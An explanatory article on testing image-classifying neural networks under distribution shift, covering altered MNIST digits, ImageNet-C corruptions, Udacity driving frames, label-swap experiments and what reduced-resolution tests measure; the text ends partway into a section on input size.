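# Testing deep neural networks under distribution shift: what the altered versions of MNIST, ImageNet and driving datasets measure

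## What a shifted test set is and what it is meant to answer

A shifted test set is a set of labelled images that differs in a known way from the images a neural network learned from. Researchers make one either by altering an existing test set (for instance, by darkening every image) or by collecting new images under different conditions. They then compare the network's results on the shifted set with its results on the original. The practical worry is that engineers often train and test a network on data from one source, then use it with another camera, in other weather or in another country.

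A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, arranged as layers of small computing units called neurons. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard account. Each neuron combines the outputs of the previous layer, applies a fixed function to the result and passes it on. The connections between neurons carry weights, which a training algorithm adjusts step by step to reduce the average error on a large number of examples with known answers. In a network that classifies images, the last layer gives a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. No programmer writes the rules that connect pixels to classes, so nobody can tell from the source code what the network will do with a darker picture, and testers have to run it on darker pictures and count the errors.

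The training set contains the labelled examples used to adjust the network's weights, and the test set contains other labelled examples that played no part in training. Accuracy is the share of test examples the network classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered test set, and the accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the shifted set, in percentage points. Clean accuracy is a good estimate of performance in use only if the images in use are statistically similar to the test images. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume this similarity, which is called the closed-world assumption.

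### The three datasets

MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. The digits come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gathered handwriting for the Census Bureau. *Cold Case* (2019), a reconstruction of how MNIST came about, reports that in NIST's first release 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training set and 500 high school students wrote a substantially harder test set. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) adds that an early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations confirmed this difference in difficulty. NIST's original split therefore tested classifiers on a new population of writers. The makers of MNIST removed this difference by mixing the two groups, and the public test set now has 5,000 images from each. Mixing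 made sense for comparing learning algorithms, but because of it a score on MNIST does not measure how well a network handles a group of writers missing from its training data.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, and most researchers use the portion prepared for an annual recognition contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this portion, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (exactly 50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers withhold the test labels, so outside researchers commonly use the validation images as a test set. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and paid crowd workers checked whether each one showed the intended object. When the organisers inspected 1,500 test images by hand, they found five labelling errors.

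The third dataset comes from a self-driving challenge run by the online education company Udacity. It has 101,396 training and 5,614 test frames from a camera behind the windshield of a moving car, each labeled with the steering angle that the human driver applied at that moment. Because steering angle is continuous, researchers score predictions by the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predicted and recorded angles. Some report 1 − MSE as "accuracy", but this figure reflects the typical size of the errors, not the share of frames steered correctly, so it is not comparable to accuracy on MNIST or ImageNet. The dataset also covers a narrow range of conditions. In their registry entry for the *Udacity Dataset*, Patel, Saridena and colleagues (2024) describe highways and residential roads in clear daytime weather, so a good test score does not show how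 well a network handles rain or darkness.

### What it means for the data to shift

Write X for an image and Y for its label. A source of data then has a joint probability distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the network is later used on. The shift can be in P(X), which describes how often each kind of image appears, or in the labelling rule P(Y|X), which gives the probability of each label for a given image.

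Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision network trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker and have less contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. The causes they list include cameras that produce blurred images, sensor mounts that wear and vibrate, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and importing a car built for American roads to Britain.

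Concept shift is a change in the labelling rule itself. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary by region across the United States. A network that learned one region's names would mislabel the same drinks in another.

Unlabelled images from the field can reveal a change in P(X), but detecting a change in P(Y|X) also requires labels from the field. The same chapter describes an extreme case in which every cat is now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect that change from the pictures alone, however many they collected.

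The formal definition has a further difficulty when no image occurs in both settings, as when one contains only daytime images and the other only night images. There is then no common point at which to compare the two labelling rules. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. The amount of movement measures the covariate shift, and the move also pairs images from the two settings so that one can compare their labels. Altered test sets avoid much of this difficulty because every altered image has a known original, whose label the tester reuses. This assumes pure covariate shift, which is sensible for a slightly brighter 7 but wrong for a 7 so blurred that no reader could tell it from a 1.

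### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Software engineers distinguish debug testing, which looks for inputs on which a program fails, from operational testing, which estimates how often the program will fail in the setting where people will use it. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) apply this distinction to neural networks. It matters for shifted test sets because the same altered images can serve both purposes.

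A tester looking for failures can darken a road frame by different degrees until a driving network steers the wrong way. Pei and colleagues show a network that correctly turns left on one frame but turns right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. This proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how many frames on a real road would trigger it, because the tester chose the darkness for its effect on the network. To measure a failure rate, a tester has to fix the degree of darkness beforehand, apply it to every test frame or to a random sample, and average the errors over all the darkened frames, including those without a failure.

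The figures in *DeepXplore* show how far the two kinds of number can diverge. Pei and colleagues started from 2,000 randomly chosen test images per run and altered each one in search of a version on which similar networks disagreed. On MNIST they tested three small networks of the LeNet family:

| Network | Accuracy on the original MNIST test set | Disagreement-causing images found |
|---|---|---|
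| LeNet-1 | 98.33% | 1,073 |
| LeNet-4 | 98.59% | 1,968 |
| LeNet-5 | 98.96% | 827 |

LeNet-4's count of 1,968 out of 2,000 is the number of times a directed search succeeded, not a 98% failure rate on altered digits. A higher count doesn't imply lower accuracy, since LeNet-4 is more accurate than LeNet-1 on the original test set but yields nearly twice as many disagreements. Pei and colleagues warn that the number of images that produce disagreements is a poor measure of test quality in vision tasks, because tiny changes to one such image produce any number of others with the same root cause.

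Li and colleagues doubt that hunting for individual failures makes much sense for neural networks. A conventional program has an intended behaviour on every input, so each failure points to a fixable mistake. A neural network is only right with some probability. Its makers expect some errors, and one wrong answer hardly tells them which weights to change. Accuracy is also meaningful only in relation to where the network is used. Their example is a hospital that is considering buying a network, trained abroad on another provider's data, to classify MRI images as malignant or benign. The hospital needs to know how the network performs on its own patients and scanners.

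The argument about the place of use is convincing, but the dismissal of single failures is less so. Pei and colleagues added 100 of the images they had found to the MNIST training data, retrained their three networks, and report 1 to 3% more improvement in average accuracy than from the same number of randomly selected or conventionally generated adversarial images. Individual failures can evidently help to repair a network, though only when many are used together. And if a car reproducibly turns into a guardrail, that is worth knowing even before anyone has estimated how often it happens. The search cannot provide that estimate, however. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, make the same complaint about this type of debug testing, that it ignores the operational profile, a statistical description of how people will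 use the software.

### From failure search to simulated conditions of use

These two papers brought the three datasets together. In 2017, Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks on five datasets. Two of the datasets concerned malicious software, and the other three were MNIST, ImageNet and the Udacity driving frames. They altered the images in these three with lighting changes and small dark patches to make the networks disagree. Two years later, Li and colleagues used the same three image datasets and seven of the nine image networks. They also applied the lighting changes and patches to the driving frames, but used the altered frames to represent the data a network might receive in use.

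Altering existing test images avoids the need to label new ones. In the hospital example, labelling one image from the field may take an expert, laboratory tests or even a biopsy, while an altered test image already has its label. But the altered images represent an imaginary setting, so the result applies to a real one only as far as the alteration resembles what happens there.

Li and colleagues simulated three causes of lost accuracy:

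- *Polluted training data*: an accident or an attack has corrupted the training set.
- *Different system settings*: for example, a network trained on high-resolution images has to work with a low-resolution camera.
- *Different physical environment*: for example, the lighting differs from that in the training images.

They ran 20 experiments, some of them controls with no simulated fault.

| Experiments | Simulated cause | Training data | Networks | Test data |
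|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | None | MNIST | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | Original digits |
| 4–6 | Polluted training data | MNIST with the labels of 8 and 0, 7 and 1, or 9 and 3 exchanged | LeNet, one per exchange | Original digits |
| 7–8 | None | Udacity | DAVE-orig, DAVE-dropout | Original frames |
| 9–10 | Physical environment | Udacity | DAVE-orig, DAVE-dropout | Frames with parts blocked |
| 11–12 | Physical environment | Udacity | DAVE-orig, DAVE-dropout | Frames with changed lighting |
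| 13–14 | None | ImageNet | VGG-19, ResNet-50 | Original photographs |
| 15–16 | System settings | ImageNet | VGG-19, ResNet-50 | Photographs at reduced resolution |
| 17–18 | Polluted training data | MNIST with 8 and 0 exchanged | LeNet-5 | 100 or 300 original digits |
| 19–20 | Physical environment | Udacity | DAVE-orig | 100 or 300 frames with parts blocked |

Only eight of the 20 experiments use altered images. The MNIST experiments leave the test digits unchanged and corrupt the training labels instead, so the training and test data differ in the labelling rule, P(Y|X), and the drop in accuracy does not measure sensitivity to blur or brightness. Li and colleagues designed the experiments to find out how closely one can estimate a network's accuracy from a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples, not to measure robustness, so they needed cases in which the true accuracy was known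 and varied. They had no reason to calibrate the patches or the resolution against any particular camera or road, and the design does not support treating the resulting drops in accuracy as facts about deployed networks.

### What to settle before running anything

Someone testing a real system has to decide which changes to expect. Hodge and colleagues place this decision at the start of development, when engineers write down the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The original data are mainly useful for finding which of these conditions are missing. The Udacity frames lack night, rain and fog, so these are the changes to consider testing. A test with small black patches is informative only if dirt or obstruction on the lens is a plausible problem for the car.

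The strength of the change also needs a limit. When engineers define the domain, they set limits on conditions such as the level of rain, and the severity of an artificial alteration should correspond to those limits. Otherwise a tester can produce almost any drop in performance by increasing the severity.

Operational accuracy, the accuracy in the actual setting, also depends on how often each condition occurs there, and no altered test set contains that proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is right on 95% of daytime images and 75% of images taken at dusk. If dusk makes up 5% of the images in use, operational accuracy is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 75 = 94%. If dusk makes up 40%, it is 87%, although the drop from day to dusk is still 20 percentage points. The mix of classes also affects operational accuracy. ImageNet's validation set has exactly 50 images of each object, and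 Dive into Deep Learning points out that photographs in the real world are not distributed so evenly.

Finally, accuracy counts every error equally. The hospital's network loses the same amount of accuracy whether it calls a malignant tumour benign or a benign one malignant, though the consequences for the patient are very different. Mean squared error penalises large steering errors more than small ones, but it gives an error of a given size the same weight on an empty straight road as on a bend beside a guardrail. A tester who knows which errors are most harmful can count them separately. Where a single error could be fatal, the tester can search for failures as well as estimate their rate.

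## Testing on altered MNIST digits

Experiments on MNIST run quickly, so researchers often try a new method on digits before they move to photographs. By 2018, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small colour photographs) each had a standard corrupted version with 15 corruptions at five severities. MNIST had no such version until Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions of their own choosing to its test digits in *MNIST-C*.

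### How Mu and Gilmer chose the corruptions

Mu and Gilmer started with 31 candidate corruptions from earlier work on robustness and image processing. They set a single severity for each one, strong enough to lower the accuracy of neural networks but weak enough to leave the digit readable. They then trained convolutional networks, which classify an image by sliding small filters across it, on various combinations of the 31. They used the results to find corruptions that had nearly the same effect on accuracy, so that they could avoid keeping near-duplicates, and kept 15.

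Mu and Gilmer chose the corruptions by four criteria. Each corruption had to lower the accuracy of various models (non-triviality). A person still had to read the same digit (semantic invariance), which they checked by looking through the images. Each corruption also had to be something a network could plausibly encounter without an attacker (realism), and the set as a whole had to cover many kinds of alteration (breadth).

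Mu and Gilmer tuned the severity of each corruption in MNIST-C until it exposed weaknesses in convolutional networks, so some drop in accuracy is built in. The size of the drop reflects that tuning, not the amount of noise or haze in any real camera. Because each corruption has only one severity, results on MNIST-C also can't show at what strength accuracy begins to fall.

Three of the 15 corruptions come closest to a change in lighting. Brightness raises the pixel values, fog overlays a computed haze, and stripe inverts the pixels in a vertical band through the centre of the image. Mu and Gilmer list all three under environmental factors, though stripe only loosely resembles a real lighting effect.

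None of the 15 selected corruptions directly tests the effect of low resolution. Pixelation, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again, was one of the 31 candidates but was not selected. Glass blur and motion blur, which were selected, also destroy fine detail, but they do so by shuffling or smearing pixels at the original resolution. The download page, *MNIST-C* (2019), still offers the pixelated digits in a separate file containing all 16 rejected versions.

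### Accuracy under each corruption

Mu and Gilmer tested six models. One was a plain convolutional network trained only on the original digits. Three others underwent adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters the training images to cause errors and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. Two of these used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction increases the network's error, within a fixed limit per pixel. The third used another neural network to generate the changes (GAN). The table gives accuracy in percent and groups the corruptions by the real-world cause that Mu and Gilmer assign to them.

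| Corruption | Assigned cause | Plain network | Second network, PGD | Third network, PGD | Third network, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.22 | 98.40 | 98.45 | 98.93 |
| Shot noise | Camera | 98.26 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.38 |
| Impulse noise | Camera | 95.20 | 57.47 | 55.72 | 50.26 |
| Motion blur | Camera | 93.67 | 93.53 | 92.42 | 92.95 |
| Shear | Camera | 97.68 | 97.02 | 97.36 | 97.39 |
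| Scale | Camera | 96.01 | 85.93 | 91.91 | 92.30 |
| Rotation | Camera | 93.73 | 91.51 | 91.45 | 92.52 |
| Translation | Camera | 56.33 | 53.75 | 60.36 | 58.88 |
| Brightness | Environment | 97.32 | 44.64 | 10.36 | 31.03 |
| Stripe | Environment | 91.47 | 62.54 | 80.20 | 76.31 |
| Fog | Environment | 91.68 | 65.21 | 50.08 | 62.31 |
| Glass blur | Environment | 94.01 | 93.93 | 94.19 | 94.74 |
| Spatter | Physical change | 97.76 | 96.00 | 95.57 | 95.96 |
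| Dotted line | Physical change | 98.09 | 93.15 | 88.92 | 91.55 |
| Zigzag | Physical change | 91.79 | 70.09 | 76.00 | 82.07 |
| Canny edges | Physical change | 67.17 | 79.76 | 80.54 | 82.62 |

The plain network loses only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy under the brightness corruption. Its two large losses are 42.9 points under translation, which moves the digit sideways or up and down, and 32.1 points under Canny edges, which replaces the digit with an outline found by an edge-detection algorithm. These two corruptions account for more than half of the points it loses across all 15.

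The loss under translation owes much to how MNIST was prepared. In *THE MNIST DATABASE*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain that they scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass at the middle of the 28 by 28 image. The training set therefore contains no off-centre digits. In a real digit reader, a program that centres each digit before classification would remove most of this shift, so the 42.9-point loss would be a poor guide to the reader's accuracy. The Canny result is even less relevant to ordinary use, since it is hard to think of a physical event that leaves only the outline of a pen stroke.

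LeCun and his co-authors also warn that the first 5,000 test digits are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. Anyone who alters only part of the test set should choose the digits at random.

### Why brightness defeats the adversarially trained networks

One of the adversarially trained networks gets 10.36% of the brightened digits right, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Mu and Gilmer attribute the poor results of adversarial training to a shortcut that Schott, Rauber and colleagues described in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, because the original scans were purely black and white and the few greys come from shrinking them. A network can therefore become robust to small changes by thresholding the input at about 0.5.

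The inspection of such a network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) shows how this works. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, the network used three, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter doesn't combine neighbouring pixels at all. It computes, for each pixel value x,

max(0, αx − β)

where α and β are constants that the network learned. The output is zero for every pixel below the threshold β/α. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the adversary may change each pixel by at most 0.3. A background pixel at 0 can rise to 0.3 at most, and the filter still gives zero. A stroke pixel at 1 can fall to 0.7 at most, and still gets through. But if a corruption adds 0.6 to every pixel, the whole background passes the threshold, and the later layers receive a pattern unlike anything in training.

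The results in the table fit this account fairly well. Brightness, fog, impulse noise and stripe all push many pixel values across the middle of their range, and the three adversarially trained networks do much worse than the plain network on all four. Under rotation, motion blur and glass blur, they stay within about two points of the plain network.

This explanation remains uncertain. The filters inspected in 2017 came from a network trained with the same method as Mu and Gilmer's second network, which has an accuracy of 44.64% under the brightness change. The 10.36% accuracy is that of their third network, which came from a different research group, and Mu and Gilmer do not report inspecting its filters. The plain network also has a different design from the other two, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation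 Models* (2019) confirms that another robustly trained MNIST network has thresholding filters, but reports no consistent relation between the number of such filters and a network's performance.

The capsule network, which groups neurons into small units, had no adversarial training in this comparison but still scored only 19.67% under brightness and 16.31% under fog, so adversarial training can't be the only cause of this failure. The last model, built by Schott and colleagues, classifies a digit by how well a learned model of each class can reproduce it. It scored 98.08% under brightness but only 24.39% under stripe. A tester who wants to claim that a network copes with "changed lighting" needs to name the change, because good results on one of these three corruptions don't carry over to the others.

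### The label swaps of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues also report lower accuracy on MNIST, but they changed the training labels rather than the test images. In three experiments, they simulated a fault by swapping two digits' labels in the training data. LeNet-5 then classified only 77% to 80% of the original test digits correctly, compared with 98.7% after normal training.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the results. If every 8 in the training set carries the label 0 and every 0 the label 8, the network learns the exchange and applies it to the test set. It then gets nearly all the 0s and 8s wrong and does about as well as before on the other eight digits. The test set has 980 zeros, according to Newman, Kilmer and Horesh (2017), in *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions*, and 974 eights, according to *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised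 Anomaly Detection* (2025). That makes 1,954 of 10,000, or 19.5%, and the expected accuracy is

98.7% × (1 − 0.195) ≈ 79.4%

Li and colleagues measured 79.5%. For the other two pairs, the training counts that Newman and colleagues list closely approximate the shares in the test set.

| Exchanged labels | Share of the digits | Expected accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 19.5% (test set) | 79.4% | 79.5% |
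| 7 and 1 | 21.7% (training set) | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| 9 and 3 | 20.1% (training set) | 78.8% | 79.1% |

The drop in accuracy almost exactly equals the combined share of the two exchanged digits, so it could have been predicted without training a network. Exchanging 7 and 1 causes the largest drop only because they are the two most common digits.

An engineer who discovers a label swap can switch the two output names back and recover the full accuracy without retraining. Renaming outputs doesn't help a network that fails on dark images. An overall accuracy of 79.5% could result from either problem, so the engineer needs to check the accuracy for each digit. After a label swap, two classes are near zero and the rest are normal.

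### Several test sets called MNIST-C

The name MNIST-C is used for more than one dataset, so an accuracy "on MNIST-C" in a recent paper may not refer to Mu and Gilmer's images. In *RECAP*, Zhang (2026) applies the 15 standard ImageNet corruptions to the MNIST test digits at five severities and calls the resulting 75 test sets MNIST-C as well. Zhang worked directly from the ImageNet version and does not cite Mu and Gilmer. The two datasets share six corruptions.

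| Set | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Both | Shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, fog, brightness |
| Mu and Gilmer only | Shear, scale, rotation, translation, stripe, spatter, dotted line, zigzag, Canny edges |
| Zhang only | Gaussian noise, defocus blur, zoom blur, snow, frost, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Zhang's set includes pixelation but omits translation and Canny edges, the two hardest corruptions for the plain network of 2019. Pixelation added 6% as much error to a small fully connected network as it did to AlexNet, the reference network, but 118% as much to ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network. AlexNet used filters learned from ImageNet photographs, and extra layers enlarged the digits, so these ratios partly reflect how Zhang adapted it to such small images.

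*Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) also describes MNIST-C as having five severity levels, although Mu and Gilmer published only one. TensorFlow's *mnist corrupted*, the package that many programmers load, does use their files, and it includes 60,000 altered training images as well as the 10,000 altered test images. If a network is trained on those altered images, the test no longer measures how well it handles a corruption that was absent from its training data. Anyone who reports a result should therefore list the corruptions, the severities, the source of the files and the images used for training.

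At higher severities, noise can also make one digit look like another. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a 5 that looks like an 8 after impulse noise fills its gaps, and a 4 that looks like a 9 after shot noise closes its gap. Zhang's set includes both corruptions at five severities. Digits are more vulnerable to this than photographs because closing a gap of a few pixels can change a digit's class, while a few hundred wrong pixels rarely make a photographed dog look like another animal.

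### What researchers use altered digits for now

Islam and colleagues use this ambiguity to test methods for learning from unreliable labels. They have a group of classifiers label the damaged digits, keep the resulting mistakes, and check whether the methods work despite them. The experiment does not measure robustness to noise as such.

Much of the other work from 2025 and 2026 tests methods for detecting a shift or adapting to it. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) trains a network on one of four small datasets, including MNIST, and checks whether it is less certain on the other three and on a perturbed version of the first. The 2025 work on anomaly detection that supplied the count of eights has a cleverer design. It trains a model only on the digit 3, in its original form and with motion blur and translation. The model then has to separate 3s from 8s when both are altered with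 stripes, Canny edges or changes in brightness. A model that flags everything unfamiliar would fail, because the altered 3s look unfamiliar too. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) includes ColoredMNIST, in which a digit's colour is a misleading clue to its class, to cover shifts other than image damage.

Digits are also simple enough to help researchers see why a network behaves as it does. The 2025 work on domain adaptation uses them partly because they allow the network's internal features to be plotted in two dimensions, and it adds altered medical images as the realistic case. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) again examines thresholds, this time in networks that store patterns in lookup tables. These networks first convert each pixel into bits, so a change in the image has an effect only if some pixel crosses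 a threshold. Some of the experiments change only the conversion step and keep the rest of the model fixed. This control, which Mu and Gilmer's comparison lacked, makes it possible to attribute a difference in accuracy to the thresholds.

### From digits to cameras

MNIST is a poor stand-in for camera images for reasons beyond its size. The digits came from black-and-white scans, with no exposure, lens or sensor noise to vary. The direction of "brightness" is also misleading, because LeCun's files use 0 for white paper and 255 for black ink. Adding to the pixel values brightens the picture as people usually display it, with white strokes on black, but would correspond to darker paper on the original sheet.

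Reduced resolution in MNIST digits has no obvious equivalent in photographs either. A stroke in a 28 by 28 image is only a few pixels wide, so halving the resolution can merge two strokes, but doing the same to a large photograph may remove nothing that matters for recognising a car. No fixed factor therefore converts a drop in accuracy on pixelated digits into the drop to expect from a cheaper, lower-resolution camera.

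Mu and Gilmer provide the best evidence against using results on digits to predict results on photographs. They report that adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs but reduces it on their altered digits. An engineer therefore cannot use accuracy on the digits to choose a network for a camera. Zhang likewise limits the claims for RECAP to the digits and says that behaviour may differ on natural images.

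*Cold Case* recovered 50,000 test digits from the original source that had never been distributed, and found slightly different error rates on them but broadly the same ranking of classifiers. MNIST scores therefore remain informative for new digits scanned and centred in the same way. They stop being informative when the preparation changes, as the 42.9 points lost to translation show.

Altered characters can still be the right test for a product that reads characters. In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) corrupted 90,950 handwritten Tamil characters, with scanned and photographed documents in mind. They added a corruption that thins the pen strokes, and in a separate test they held out 226 of the 753 writers so that, as in MNIST, no writer appears in both the training and the test set. One of their two resolution tests, "scale", resizes a character to 128, 64, 32, 16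 or 8 pixels and then back to its original 64. The first two levels lose almost nothing, so a network's accuracy there is little guide to how it handles a low-resolution scan. The results at 32 pixels and below are the relevant ones.

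## Testing on degraded and low-resolution ImageNet images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard collection of damaged photographs. Two of its corruptions resemble a loss of resolution, but "lower resolution" can mean several things, and a network's accuracy depends heavily on which one the tester chooses.

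### The construction of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This gives 75 altered versions of the set, or 3.75 million images. The corruptions fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions, with typical causes |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (poor light), shot noise (the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
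| Blur | Defocus blur (lens out of focus), glass blur (frosted windows), motion blur (fast camera movement), zoom blur (camera rushing towards an object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost (ice crystals on a lens or window), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast (lighting and the object's colour), elastic transformation (stretching or squeezing of small regions), pixelation (enlargement of a low-resolution image), JPEG compression |

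Real fog varies even at the same density, so the program generates a new fog cloud for every image and varies the other corruptions where it can. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files. The noisy images therefore also have slight compression damage, and anyone who regenerates the noise without compressing the images gets a slightly different test.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions. They supply four others for tuning a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

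They define the quantity they want to measure as

E<sub>c∼C</sub> [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Here f is the network, x an image, y its label and c a corruption drawn from a set C. The expression is the average accuracy on corrupted images, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Like other altered test sets, ImageNet-C does not include these frequencies, so a plain average treats heavy snow as if it were as common as a slightly brighter day. Such an average can still rank networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich do this with the mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network.

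### Pixelation and JPEG compression

Pixelation and JPEG compression are the corruptions closest to a change of resolution. Pixelation shrinks the image with a box filter, which replaces each block of pixels with its average, and then enlarges it with the same filter, so that each remaining pixel becomes a square of uniform color. JPEG compression keeps the number of pixels but stores the fine variation within small blocks only coarsely. At low quality, the detail disappears and the block edges become visible. The settings for both corruptions are in the program code, which the Python package yamle adapts for images of different sizes.

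| Severity | Each side shrinks to | Pixels per side, from 224 | Share of pixels left | JPEG quality setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 134 | 36% | 25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 112 | 25% | 18 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 89 | 16% | 15 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 67 | 9% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 56 | 6% | 7 |

For images of 64 by 64 pixels, the same code uses milder settings. Severity 5 shrinks each side only to half its length, which is what severity 2 does to a large image. Anyone reporting a result on pixelated images should therefore give the shrinking factor as well as the severity level.

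Networks that are more accurate on clean images are not always more accurate on pixelated or JPEG-compressed ones. VGG-19 misclassifies 27.6% of the original validation images and AlexNet 43.5%, yet on pixelated images VGG-19 makes 2% more errors than AlexNet over the five severities. With batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values to a standard range, VGG-19 makes 15% fewer errors than AlexNet. ResNet-50 makes 23% fewer. Under JPEG compression, the small network SqueezeNet makes 34% more errors than AlexNet, although its clean accuracy is slightly higher.

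### Three operations called a change of resolution

Suppose a network normally receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, and a tester wants to know how it handles "64-pixel images". The tester can process a 500-by-375-pixel photograph in at least two ways to find out, and an engineer who installs a cheaper camera changes the network's input in a third way.

The usual test shrinks the image and enlarges it again. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, use these steps:

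1. Shrink the photograph to 64 pixels on its shorter side by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a smooth curve through the surrounding ones.
2. Enlarge the result by bicubic interpolation until the shorter side has 224 pixels.
3. Cut out the central square of 224 by 224 pixels and pass it to the network.

The network still receives 224 by 224 pixels, and objects still fill the same share of the frame. But these pixels are now enlarged from a central square of only 64 by 64, so fine details such as whiskers and lettering are lost. Bicubic enlargement gives a smooth blur, whereas the box filter in ImageNet-C gives flat squares with hard edges that were never in the scene.

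Small differences in how images are prepared can change the measured accuracy. One network in the LR0.FM study averages 28.1% accuracy on images reduced to 16 pixels when they are prepared with the steps above, and 25.0% with a different preparation that includes cropping before enlargement.

The second operation changes the size of the network's input:

1. Shrink the photograph by bilinear interpolation, a simpler weighted average of neighbouring pixels, until its shorter side is slightly longer than the desired input. For an input of 64 pixels, that is about 73.
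2. Cut out the central square of 64 by 64 pixels.
3. Pass this small square to the network without enlarging it.

Many convolutional networks can process smaller images directly, because they average over all positions before the final layer. Detail is lost here too, but the objects also shrink. A dog's head that spans 100 pixels in the normal input now spans 29, while the network's filters still cover the same number of pixels. Engineers reduce the input size to save computing time, which is nearly proportional to the number of pixels (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020, *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*).

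A different camera changes the image before the network's own program resizes and crops it. The lens projects a more or less sharp image onto the sensor, which measures the light at each pixel with some random noise. The camera's software then fills in the missing colours, suppresses noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file.

Shrinking a good photograph does not reproduce this chain, and it can reduce noise rather than add it. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels, for example, cuts independent noise to 1/√16, or a quarter, of its original strength. A cheap camera with a small sensor has no extra pixels to average, so its pictures can be much noisier than shrunken photographs of the same size. Testers can add noise to the shrunken images with software, but they then have to measure how much noise the real camera produces.

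Pathak and colleagues say that their reduction in resolution imitates low-resolution cameras and distant objects in surveillance footage. They also show the network's five best guesses for a handful of real low-resolution images from Google, whose exact resolution is unknown. These examples illustrate the problem but are far too few to show that accuracy on artificially reduced images predicts accuracy with a real camera, so it is safer to read the results as the effect of missing detail alone.

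### The ImageNet results of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues had the camera in mind when they tested two networks on ImageNet photographs at reduced resolution.

| Network | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on downsampled images | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 72.7% | 63.3% | 9.4 points |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 68.8% | 7.1 points |

Li and colleagues describe the alteration only as downsampling and show one example image. They don't give the shrinking factor or the interpolation method, so readers can't tell how severe the downsampling behind the two drops was. A drop of 9.4 points would be alarming if the images had lost a tenth of their width but reassuring if they had lost nine tenths. Their published code may include the factor, which anyone repeating the test would need.

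The paper also does not specify whether the images were enlarged again. They probably were, because the standard VGG-19 accepts only one input size.

If both networks received the same images, comparing their drops in accuracy is more informative than either drop alone. VGG-19 loses 2.3 points more than ResNet-50, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference because the sampling error of each accuracy is about 0.2 points with 50,000 images. VGG-19 also does worse than ResNet-50 on the pixelated images in ImageNet-C. An engineer therefore has some reason to prefer ResNet-50 to VGG-19 for blurry pictures, but can't predict from these results how much accuracy either network would lose with a given camera.

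### Input size and the apparent size of objects

In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed that networks trained with the standard ImageNet procedure do not perform best on images of the size they were trained on, and traced the reason to cropping.

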